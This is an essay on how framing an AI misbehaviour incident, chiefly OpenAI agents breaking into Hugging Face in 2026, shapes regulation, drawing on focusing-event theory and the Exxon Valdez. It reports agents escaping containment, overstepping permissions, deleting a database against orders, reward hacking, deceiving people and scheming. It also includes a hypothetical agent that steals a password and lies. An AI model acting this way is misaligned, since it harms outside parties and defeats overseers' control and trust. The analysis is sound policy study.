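# How the framing of the first major AI misbehaviour incident could shape regulation

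## What is an AI misbehaviour incident, and in what ways can it be read?

An AI misbehaviour incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or oversteps its permissions in the real world without anyone directing it to. People who examine an incident usually start from the same log of the system's actions, but they often disagree about what it shows. If the log records the system breaking into another company's computer, one reader may see a plot by the system, another a blunder, and a third a lapse by the company that owns the system. Research on earlier disasters suggests that the interpretation people choose influences which laws politicians propose, what companies change and what researchers study.

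People can read the same incident very differently. In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When OpenAI published its full account in August, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) quoted two people from the security industry. Julie Nicholson of Advania UK found the behaviour strikingly human and said that the agent (an AI system that carries out long series of actions with little supervision) "chose to deceive people". Cris Thomas of the software firm Semgrep argued that, among other things, humans rather than the AI had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and carried on after the warning signs.

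### Misbehaviour and misuse

In misuse, a person directs the harm and the AI system is a tool. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay on AI policy, recalls a clear case from November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude model to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The hackers still directed the operations themselves.

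The distinction is not always as clear as in that example. The same essay describes a break-in at a Mexican water utility by human attackers who had not planned to touch the physical equipment. According to the industrial security firm Dragos, Claude identified the control systems on its own and planned a route to them. The incident began as misuse and arguably became something else partway through.

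*The Shadow Self* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, formally classifies any action outside the set of ethically acceptable ones as a loss of control. It divides these losses into misuse, malfunction and misalignment according to what triggered them. A record of actions can therefore show that control failed without showing which of the three it was.

Laboratory demonstrations fall outside the definition too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a test in which a model tried to blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The company, the executive and the emails were all fictional. Such tests are evidence about what models might do, but nobody outside this one was harmed.

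### One log entry, four explanations

Suppose a library asks an AI agent to match 4,000 catalogue records against a national database, and tells it to stay off the server that holds staff files. The next morning the log shows that the agent opened the staff server at 2.14 a.m.

The most ordinary explanation is a malfunction. A fault in the library's address list sent requests for the catalogue to the staff server, and the agent followed the list. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls this "pure malfunction", where the system stops working as intended although its goals have not diverged from what people wanted.

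Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers or users want. Perhaps the library's agent read the instruction but gave it less weight than finishing the job, used the staff server because it was faster, and mentioned this in its morning report. In that case nothing malfunctioned, but the agent was trying to get the work done without giving enough weight to the rules the library wanted it to follow.

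Reward hacking is a form of misalignment in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose the library grades the agent on the number of records marked as matched, using a program on the staff server. The agent opens the server, learns how the program counts, and marks all 4,000 records as matched without checking any. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) illustrates this old problem with a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

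Scheming is a form of misalignment in which the system hides from its developers that it is pursuing aims they do not share. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. In the library example, the agent copies an administrator's password so that it can return after the job ends, and reports that it never left the catalogue.

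The log entry for 2.14 a.m. is the same every time. The explanations come apart on three other points.

| Explanation | Did it know it was breaking a rule? | Did it hide this from people? | Did it have an aim beyond its task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain malfunction | No | No | No |
| Misalignment, openly reported | Yes | No | No |
| Reward hacking | Often | Sometimes | No, though the score has displaced the task |
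| Scheming | Yes | Yes | In the library case, yes; as a general requirement, disputed |

Real cases seldom fit the table neatly. Evidence about what a system knew comes mostly from its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had a live internet connection, although its instructions said it had none. The model reasoned that on the real internet its next step would be an actual attack and "not okay". It then concluded that the setting was staged, and went ahead. Neither "it knew" nor "it did not know" describes the model's reasoning well. Chains of thought may also become less useful as evidence, since CSIS cites work suggesting that future models may learn to omit or disguise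 their reasoning.

How an incident of concealment is read depends largely on whom the AI deceives. IST recounts tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented online identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The agent deceived an outsider, but whether it was scheming, as the term is usually defined, depends on whether it also hid anything from the people running the test.

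The sharpest disagreement concerns the last column. Shaffer Shane and colleagues require only misalignment and covertness, so a coding agent that covertly bypasses a guardrail to finish its assigned work can count as scheming. Many alignment researchers reserve the word for the rarer and worse case of a model that hides its misalignment over a long period to pursue a distant goal. The two senses blur in IST's account, which names scheming among the worrying behaviours in the incidents of summer 2026 but also finds that the agents were intent on the task at hand and had no broader goal. Both statements can be true only if "scheming" has the looser sense. The public will probably understand the word in the stricter sense, for which there is much less evidence. CSIS notes that no study has shown a deployed frontier model to have lasting malign objectives.

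"Malfunction" has a similar problem. *The Shadow Self* keeps it apart from misalignment, whereas *The Loss of Control Playbook* treats misalignment as one kind of malfunction. So when the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, put the Hugging Face intrusion down to a "malfunction during testing" in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, the label could mean a broken machine or a misaligned one. (An AI system wrote the entry, which is not an official OECD view.)

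### Three readings

A frame is an interpretation of what went wrong in an event, who is responsible and what people should do about it. Three frames recur in arguments about AI incidents. In the scheming frame, an AI system acted against people on purpose. In the error frame, the system malfunctioned or pursued its task badly, without hostile aims. Most reward hacking fits this frame. In the negligence frame, people or companies failed to take proper care.

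The negligence reading can be combined with either of the others because it concerns what people did, while the others concern the machine. If the library's IT manager had watched the agent try the staff server twice in the previous week and left it connected, the manager would be at fault whether the agent was following a bad address or collecting passwords. In its own account of July 2026, OpenAI names reward hacking as a primary driver, but the account also shows, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

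Some advocates of the negligence reading resist the combination. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk giving the company a defence. They also deny that model outputs reflect any independent intent or knowledge, but their first argument doesn't depend on this, since a court can hold a dog's owner liable for a bite without settling what the dog had in mind. Their worry about attention is harder to dismiss, because an inquiry has limited time and could spend most of it on a story about a rogue machine. The law professor Kate Klonick makes a milder case in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She grants that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication but thinks their frame leads lawmakers to the wrong fixes.

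People also disagree about how reassuring the error reading is. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, addresses the objection that the models were only doing what OpenAI had told them to do. It replies that the same was true of the "paperclip maximizer", the imaginary AI in a well-known thought experiment that destroys the world because someone asked it for as many paperclips as possible. On this view, a machine with no hostile aims can still be very dangerous. But the essay also adopts the writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a true "rogue AI", which has left its servers and is acting to evade human control.

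Readings of an incident form early and can change. The day after OpenAI's first disclosure, Fatimah (2026) used the word "rogue" in the headline of *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, while the company statements quoted in the article used the terms "cyber incident" and "security incident". In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the event mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

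Whether an incident is read as accidental or deliberate can matter to people handling an emergency as well as to those writing laws, because a response team that misreads it would start with the wrong plan. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends something like a circuit breaker when control fails by accident, and an escalating response when an AI system is deliberately undermining control.

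### Which incident came first?

Small incidents are common. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 transcripts shared on the social network X and found 698 incidents of scheming, or something close to it, between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose 1.7-fold, so more discussion alone probably does not explain the growth. Wider use of agents might explain a good part of it. Calling an incident the "first" means little unless it was also "major", and people measure that differently.

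If deaths are the measure, the first major incident could be the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian. An early candidate by public alarm is "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 professed love to a journalist and threatened some of its users, though it could do little besides talk. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after being told to change nothing. This caused real damage, but only to one customer, who had chosen to use the agent.

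The other candidates from 2026 have stronger claims to be the first major incident. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had got out of a test environment. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, the company found out when a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from the model. The UK's AI Security Institute called the false-identities case the first in which risks from autonomy and deception had appeared clearly in a real-world setting without specific prompting. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that ranks loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem, calls the Hugging Face intrusion in July the first known case of its severity. The word "known" matters, because the page's own timeline includes two earlier episodes involving OpenAI agents that came to light only in September. The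 agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, and had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that July brought little that was new. Its most serious example is a series of attacks on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, in which thieves took hundreds of millions of records. These attacks were probably more harmful than the Hugging Face intrusion, but a human attacker started them, so they count as misuse and are not candidates for the first major AI misbehaviour incident. The Mythos escape is a candidate, but Anthropic had reported it deep inside a 244-page technical document.

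There is a case for treating the July 2026 incident as the first major one because it combined several features that no earlier candidate did. The victim, Hugging Face, was an outside company that had not agreed to be involved. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which calls this the most widely covered incident in its catalogue, confirms that no attacker directed the agents. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audited 22 incidents, and this was the largest of the seven that involved several agents, with about 1,200 agents on an improvised message channel and about 700 in the intrusion. Some of the evidence also comes from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and outside investigators later published their own findings, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises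 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

"Major" is the weak part of the claim. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. He also notes that the new AI safety laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach is the strongest candidate for a first major incident, but it would not count as major by that standard.

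### Warning shots and disasters

Many people called the intrusion a warning shot, partly because it did limited damage. They meant an incident that does limited harm but leads people to take a larger future danger seriously. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, quotes a stricter definition, which requires a warning shot to be a global catastrophe. It also gives a milder term, "warning sign", for any event that raises concern about a category of existential risk. Most people who applied "warning shot" to the events of July 2026 meant something closer to the milder term.

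An incident is a disaster if it does enough damage, whatever people do afterwards, while whether it is a warning shot depends on how people respond. An incident that does little harm and that everyone forgets is neither. AI Impacts rates the harm from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania as too small to measure, yet the accident reinforced a tightening of safety rules that had already begun, and decades passed before anyone in the United States started building a new nuclear plant. Chernobyl, seven years later, was a disaster by any account and also changed policy.

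Nobody could have known in July 2026 whether the intrusion was a warning shot, because that depended on how people would react. When OpenAI called it a warning shot "for us and for the world" in August, it was partly predicting that reaction and partly asking for it. The phrase also leaves open what the warning is about. OpenAI took it to concern highly capable agents without proper safeguards, while Klonick wanted Congress to regulate the company's testing practices.

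## When does a disaster change what governments work on?

Governments rewrite the law after some disasters but not others. The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential explanation in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people who worked on health care and transport policy. The book introduced the idea of a focusing event, a sudden and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. It also described the policy window, the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide.

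### How a policy window opens

Kingdon pictured policymaking as three mostly independent streams. The problem stream contains everything that competes for officials' attention. Officials learn about problems from statistics such as the unemployment rate, feedback on existing programmes and sometimes a disaster. In the policy stream, people develop proposals and promote them as solutions. The politics stream covers which party holds power, what organised interests want and what elected officials believe the public mood is.

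Suppose a road bridge collapses. People who had never thought about bridges now want to know whether others are safe. An engineers' association that has wanted yearly inspections for a decade argues that an inspection would have found the crack. If the governing party also sees an advantage in acting, an inspection law can pass within months. Kingdon calls people like the engineers, who wait for a chance to attach their solution to a problem, "policy entrepreneurs".

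The engineers had their proposal before the bridge fell. That order matters because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch. They add that most windows for policy change close before anyone uses them.

Kingdon's framework is meant for situations in which there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis put it. Disasters usually fit that description. When a tanker hits a reef, the problem could be lax regulation, a crew's inattention one day, or a country's demand for oil, and each of these suits a different proposal.

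### Birkland's definition and what he measured

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on and even a policymaker's personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, narrowed it to something researchers could measure. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote his definition of a "potential focusing event", which has five parts:

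- The event is sudden. An earthquake gives no warning at all, and a hurricane gives a few days.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, so a near miss can qualify.
- The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable place or on a "community of interest", meaning people who share some characteristic or activity.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. This leaves officials and companies little chance to settle the matter quietly among specialists.

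Birkland included the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) applied the idea to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded each event's size, such as the deaths and property damage it caused, and its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. He then measured how much the political agenda grew over the following two years. He also examined who testified before US congressional committees and whether they named particular disasters.

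He concluded that different kinds of disaster lead to different kinds of politics. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified more often than before and were more likely to name specific spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general. The Three Mile Island accident, which left no visible damage and occurred in an already polarised field, had results that were less concrete.

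These models measured how much people discussed an event but largely left out what they said about it. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) acknowledges this gap, which is serious for anyone interested in framing.

### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

The Exxon Valdez spill is the best-known example in this research of a disaster that changed government policy, and the events leading up to that change began more than twenty years before the spill. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled 29 million gallons of oil off Britain and France. Two years later a blowout at an offshore platform spilled about 700,000 gallons near Santa Barbara, and Americans watched on television as the oil reached Californian beaches. Congress responded in 1970 by making spillers liable for cleanup costs up to a limit and setting up a small federal fund.

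Other federal and state laws followed, and some conflicted. In 1975 the administration sent Congress a bill to replace them with a single system of liability and compensation. Walter Jones was one of the bill's original sponsors and later chaired the House committee responsible for it. In *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, Jones (1989) writes that the main obstacle was pre-emption, the question of whether the federal law should override the states' own liability laws and cleanup funds.

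The House passed some version of the bill in five Congresses. In 1977, after a tanker broke up off Nantucket, the House vote was 322 to 59. The Senate passed its own version only ten days before the session ended, too late to reconcile the two. In 1980 the House vote was 288 to 11, but by then Congress had shifted its attention from oil to toxic waste at places such as Love Canal, in New York State. It dropped the oil provisions and passed a law on hazardous waste, which became known as "Superfund", originally the oil bill's nickname. The Reagan administration then opposed the oil bill until 1984. In 1986 Congress approved a tax to pay for an oil spill fund but not the law needed to create the fund.

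Two very large spills during these years were not enough to get the bill passed. The Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons of oil off Brittany in 1978, and the Ixtoc I well in the Gulf of Mexico leaked at least 125 million gallons starting in June 1979.

Jones introduced the latest version of his bill on 16 March 1989, according to the timeline in *30 Years Ago*, published by the US ocean and weather agency, NOAA. Eight days later the Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil, which eventually reached more than 1,100 miles of coastline, by NOAA's figures. On 21 June Jones's committee approved the bill, including his own amendment to keep much of the pre-emption. Over the next three days, ships spilled oil in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas. The House passed the bill by 375 votes to 5 in November, and the Senate passed an amended version ten days later.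 After long negotiations, both chambers approved the final text with no votes against, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990.

The Act required oil companies to have spill response plans and phased in double-hulled tankers. It did not override state law. Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, reports that this was one of the last points Congress settled. The spill therefore ended the deadlock partly because Jones's side gave up a position it had defended for most of fourteen years.

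The location of the Exxon Valdez spill probably mattered more than its size in prompting government action. Size cannot explain why this spill led to action when others had not, since Ixtoc released more than ten times as much oil. The small Santa Barbara spill had helped produce a law because the oil landed on American beaches, and the Exxon Valdez polluted a place that Americans thought of as wilderness. Birkland also points to television, which by 1989 could show the whole country pictures of oiled animals as events unfolded.

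Politics also helped. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Mulkern that Bush wanted an environmental record to run on. The oil industry supported the final Act, and 1989 was not an election year, so Congress had time to negotiate. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico was also a major spill, but many of these conditions were missing. Nearly four months after the explosion, a bill to lift the limit on oil companies' liability was still stuck in the Senate, although Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House.

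Birkland's book credits public outrage over the Exxon Valdez with ending a "fourteen-year logjam". Other writers give that spill less credit. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous vote partly to the three June spills, which happened within a single day. Kurtz (2004), in *Coastal Oil Pollution*, argues that crises mix with other short- and long-term factors that can help or hinder change. Given how often the bill had failed, it probably would not have passed in 1990 without a shock. But the record suggests the shock worked because a bill already existed and few powerful people still wanted to stop it.

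### The contest after an event

People who want change after a disaster have to move fast, because alarm fades and the drawbacks of each proposal become clearer. Their opponents can often wait. Birkland describes how the National Rifle Association and its allies respond to school shootings by saying that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain and by warning against hasty decisions. Both arguments help to delay action. Opponents can also dispute what the event means. DeLeo and colleagues note that in bitterly contested fields each side fills the debate with its own version of the problem to leave less room for the other's. They give this as a reason school shootings attract so much attention but seldom change policy.

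Proposals written before a disaster have a large advantage. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Birkland observes that many of its provisions, if not most, had been on the American right's wish list for years. The hijackers had carried weapons past the checkpoints and forced their way into the cockpits, and Congress dealt with both screening and cockpit doors. But aviation security specialists also used the occasion to promote better bomb detectors and tighter checks on airport staff, most of which they had discussed long before.

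This case led Birkland to criticise his own earlier theory as "mechanistic". He had assumed that a disaster makes its causes clearer and so narrows the debate. He now expects an event to prompt many explanations and proposals at first, most of which are dropped as people discover what is politically or legally possible. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, music and lax parenting. Congress could not easily restrict entertainment or run local schools, and the gun lobby blocked gun control, so Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security.

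### Attention, law and learning

People who say a disaster "changed everything" often conflate three results. The first is attention, which researchers can measure by counting news stories, speeches or hearings. The second is a change in the law. The third is learning, in which policymakers use what the event revealed to make another one less likely or less harmful.

A disaster can draw attention without leading to a new law, as school shootings often do, and even when a law passes, it may not reflect much learning. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters send more money to existing programmes without asking whether those programmes work. There is some reason to suspect that the Patriot Act involved little learning, since Congress passed it more than a year before the official commission on the September 11 attacks started work. The Oil Pollution Act seems to reflect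 more, because its rules on double hulls and response plans addressed weaknesses that the Exxon Valdez spill had exposed. *Policy Shock*, a book on how industrialised democracies respond to major crises, finds a similarly wide range of responses, from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to tighter standards and reorganised institutions.

Policymakers may also learn more or less deeply from a disaster. In what scholars call instrumental learning, they find out that a particular tool works badly and adjust it. In social learning, they rethink what the problem is and what causes it. A first AI incident could easily lead only to instrumental learning, such as a rule about how companies isolate the computers they use for tests, with no wider discussion of which systems they should build.

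### Where the theory fits badly

Many disasters do not lead to policy change. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested the link between disasters and reform in 85 countries. Governments had rated their own progress on 22 activities meant to reduce disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study compared the floods, storms and other hazards of 2007 to 2011 with the change in those ratings by 2011 to 2015. Countries that had suffered more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve more, and if anything improved slightly less. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, had disasters of similar severity relative to their own past, yet Chile reported large improvements and Japan almost none.

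The study relies on governments' grades of themselves, and its average scores for gradual progress could miss one important law. It also covers only natural hazards, where there are fewer companies to blame than after an oil spill. Even so, it is strong evidence against the common belief that a big enough disaster will force a government to act.

It also shows why the choice of cases matters. Researchers who study only disasters that led to laws will find that disasters lead to laws. Birkland admits that scholars tend to choose "domains prone to disaster" and so may partly be selecting cases by their outcome. If the Senate had blocked the oil bill again in 1990, the Exxon Valdez might now be on Jones's list of spills that changed little.

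Slow harms complicate Birkland's definition of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 met only part of it. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, because US officials had weeks of warning from China. It also affected the whole world instead of one place, and health officials knew about the virus at least a week before most of the public did. Yet COVID-19 took over politics much as a focusing event does. The researchers counted mentions of infectious diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times from 1995 to 2020, and found that COVID-19 had a stronger effect on both than SARS, Ebola, bird flu or swine flu.

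The pandemic also shows that a disaster can produce many laws without much learning. Congress passed eleven pandemic-related laws between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package, but none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. The clearest learning was instrumental, meaning it was about how to make a policy work better. Congress loosened the rules of a loan scheme after small businesses complained.

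DeLeo and colleagues suggest treating focusing events and statistical indicators as two ends of a continuum. They sort events by how quickly the signs of a problem build up and by how long its effects last. SARS rose quickly and was soon over. Bird flu built up over several years, which gave officials time to prepare. COVID-19 rose quickly and lasted, and a crisis of that kind can open several policy windows. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected small AI scheming incidents from social media, and the growing count of these incidents is closer to an indicator than to a focusing event.

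Repeated disasters can make government action more or less likely. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to open windows for policy change, while accumulated experience did. Birkland suspects that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent. Both can be true if a second disaster strengthens the case for action while people still remember the first, as in June 1989, but a steady series of disasters comes to seem normal.

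The public may also have become harder to alarm. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Searches were significantly lower for the later two groups. The paper attributes the decline to political polarisation and the pandemic's flood of information and misinformation, which it argues have weakened the stories people tell about disasters. This explanation is less certain than the decline itself, because each group has only six storms, hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in where they land, and people may have turned to sources other than Google. If people have become harder to alarm, an AI incident in 2026 would need to be more striking than one in 2016 to get the same attention.

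### Scoring an imagined AI incident

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the computers of a freight-booking company. It reads customer contracts for two days and changes nothing. Nobody is hurt, but the freight company loses a week's business while it checks its systems. The developer discovers the intrusion, tells the freight company and a government agency, and announces it publicly nine days later.

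| Birkland's criterion | The freight-company incident | Does it meet the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | The public hears of it in a single day, without warning | Yes |
| Relatively rare | Few earlier cases had an outside company as the victim | Yes, until there are more |
| Harmful, or reveals possible future harm | A week's lost business; people disagree about what could come next | Barely on actual harm; disputed on future harm |
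| Concentrated on a place or community | One company, and perhaps others that hold similar data | Weakly |
| Policymakers and public learn together | A government agency knew nine days earlier | No |

The incident could still get on to the agenda, as COVID-19 did despite a poor score, but it would lack much of what helped the oil bill in 1989. There would be no pictures as striking as those of oiled seabirds, and a freight company is not a very sympathetic victim. The nine days would also give the developer time to prepare its own account before anyone else could. Congress would be most likely to act if somebody had already drafted a suitable bill, and that draft might then shape the new law more than the details of the intrusion would.

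The third criterion would matter most. The Exxon Valdez did damage that anyone could see, whereas the freight incident would matter mainly for what it suggested about the future. People who believed the agent had aims of its own would see an early sign of something much worse, while those who blamed a badly designed test would see a fault that the developer could correct before the next test.

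## How does a story about the cause point to a remedy?

People who disagree about the cause of a disaster usually also disagree about what to do next. The political scientist Deborah Stone explained why in her 1989 article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*. She argued that political actors compose accounts of a problem's cause that blame someone, and that this blame implies whoever caused the harm should stop, act differently, compensate the victims or face punishment. Stone called these accounts causal stories.

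A causal story can also turn a misfortune into something a government can act on. Farmers who think a drought is bad luck can only ask for relief payments. If someone shows that a bottling company upstream has been draining the river, the farmers can ask for a limit on how much water the company takes.

### Four kinds of cause

Stone classifies causes by whether anyone guided the action that led to the harm, and by whether anyone intended the consequences.

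| | Someone intended the consequences | Nobody intended the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Guided action | Intentional cause: tobacco companies went on selling cigarettes after receiving evidence that they were harmful | Inadvertent cause: a US law of 2001, meant to close gaps in pupils' achievement, led schools to neglect art, history and music |
| Unguided action | Mechanical cause: a landmine injures whoever steps on it, years after soldiers buried it | Accidental cause: a hurricane destroys a town |

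The tobacco, school and hurricane examples come from *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on public administration. The tobacco companies presumably wanted to sell cigarettes rather than to make people ill, so "intentional" has to cover harm caused knowingly as well as harm caused on purpose. Political critics can therefore move a company's conduct from the inadvertent cell to the intentional one if they can show that it knew of a danger.

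The mechanical cell, the least intuitive, covers cases where a person wants the result but something without a will of its own brings it about. The soldiers who buried the landmine wanted it to injure people, though they chose neither the moment nor the victim. *Developing Causal Stories* also puts the false missile alert that caused panic in Hawaii in 2018 in this cell, because officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for their slow correction. That example fits badly, since nobody wanted the panic.

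Each side in a dispute has reasons to put the harm in a different category. The accused would like it to be seen as an accident, for which nobody is held responsible. If they can't show that, their next best defence is that they didn't intend the harm, and preferably that nobody could have foreseen it. Their accusers try to show intent. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader argued that car makers had economised on safe design, at a time when most people blamed crashes on drivers. Blaming manufacturers gives governments a reason to regulate how companies build cars, rather than to add more traffic police.

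An accused company can also agree that the harm was intentional but blame somebody else for it. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal released a toxic gas that killed up to 3,500 people almost at once. Jasanoff points out in *Restoring reason* that everyone soon agreed on the physical cause, a leak from a tank into which water had seeped, but never on who was responsible. Union Carbide, the American parent company, said that a disgruntled employee had sabotaged the plant, which would have cleared the company of legal and moral liability. Other people blamed the company's negligence or the failures of the Indian state. Many Indian critics went further and accused a global power structure of letting multinationals commit "genocide" in poor countries. A court could deal with a saboteur or a negligent company, but fixing the problem these critics described would have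 required changing the world economy.

### Heroes, villains and evidence

Researchers have tried to measure whether stories of this kind change minds. Much of their work uses the Narrative Policy Framework, which divides every political story into the same parts. Shanahan, Jones and colleagues describe these parts in *The Narrative Policy Framework*. A story has a setting and a plot, and its characters may include a victim who is harmed, a villain who does the harm and a hero who promises to put things right. The moral is usually the policy the storyteller wants. The framework uses Stone's four causes to describe how a story assigns blame.

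One of the framework's better-supported findings is about heroes. Michael Jones, one of its founders, showed people different stories about climate change. Whatever their earlier views, they tended to feel warmer towards the hero than towards the other characters. The more they liked the hero, the more willing they were to accept that climate change was a threat and to support the policy in the story. Some of this link may arise because people who already favour a policy warm to whoever champions it.

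The evidence about villains is thinner. *The Blame Game* (Shanahan, Adams and colleagues, 2014) tested stories in which someone causes harm on purpose. According to the summary in *The Narrative Policy Framework*, these stories had some short-term success in moving public opinion towards the storyteller's side. In a separate experiment on campaign finance, mechanical causes were more persuasive to people who knew a lot about politics. Neither study was about AI, so applying them to it is a guess. If both results carry over, the story of a scheming machine might do well with the general public for a few weeks and less well with the specialists who draft laws.

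A causal story can change what people should rationally want even when everyone has the same data. *Causal Narratives*, an economics paper that tests such stories experimentally, uses the example of parents who notice that teenagers who spend more time on social media are more often depressed. One story reads the link like this:

ban → social media use → depression

If that is right, a ban reduces use and so reduces depression. In the other story, depressed teenagers turn to social media:

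ban → social media use ← depression

A ban still reduces use, but it doesn't affect depression, because in this case use does not cause depression. The correlation is the same in both cases, and a parent who believes the wrong story will choose a useless remedy.

An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose agents break out more often from tests with loose barriers. If the loose barriers are the cause, tightening them will help a great deal. But the developer may also loosen the barriers mainly when testing its most capable agents, which may be the most likely to break out of any test. Tighter barriers would then help less than the developer would expect from the raw figures.

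There is also some direct evidence about AI and lawmakers. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2021, in which the two researchers and an AI think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislators. Some received a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information, and a control group received only background about the think tank. The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, found that stories raised engagement by 34% over the control group, and expert information by 28%.

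The experiment measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar, not by how they voted. The emails varied whether AI appeared as an ethical problem or as a matter of economic and technological competition, but not who was to blame. Legislators were equally interested in both framings. So a story seems to help get a busy legislator to look at AI, but the experiment can't show whether a different story would have led the same legislator to support a different law.

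### Where an AI model fits in the table

Stone's table already covers machines in two of its cells. Mechanical causes, in which a machine carries out a human will, include things that people have "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain consequences. Accidental causes, which involve no will, include machines that run amok.

With a little effort, we can usually work out who is responsible for what a simple program does. Schneier (2015), in *When Thinking Machines Break the Law*, describes a bot that two Swiss artists set up to spend $100 a week on a random item from an online black market. It bought trainers and a baseball cap with a hidden camera, but also ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. The artists chose the market and the method, though not the drugs, and people traditionally hold whoever controls a machine responsible for what it does. Schneier worries that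 this link between control and responsibility weakens as machines become more autonomous.

A model that pursues a goal no person chose is much harder to place in Stone's table. Unlike a hurricane, it selects steps that lead towards something, so its actions have a direction. But no human gave them that direction, and Stone's guided actions are human ones. The mechanical cell doesn't fit either, because it requires a person who wanted the result. That cell does fit misuse, as when hackers direct an AI system to break into a government agency.

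The table becomes usable again if it is filled in separately for the company and for the model. If the library is treated as the actor in the case where its AI agent opened a forbidden staff server, the inadvertent cell fits best. Its managers deliberately gave the agent a job and a network connection, but none of them wanted it to read staff files. If a manager had seen the agent's earlier attempts and left the server connected to save time, critics would have grounds to argue for the intentional cell, as they did with tobacco.

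If the actor is the model, the answer depends on facts that can't be determined from the log entry. An agent that followed a faulty address list belongs in the accidental cell with other machines that run amok. An agent that knowingly took a forbidden short cut to finish its work is closer to the inadvertent cell, because it meant to open the server but any harm to the staff was a side effect. Most reward hacking belongs there too. Only the agent that copied a password for later use and lied about it belongs in the intentional cell, and only if one is willing to attribute intentions to a model.

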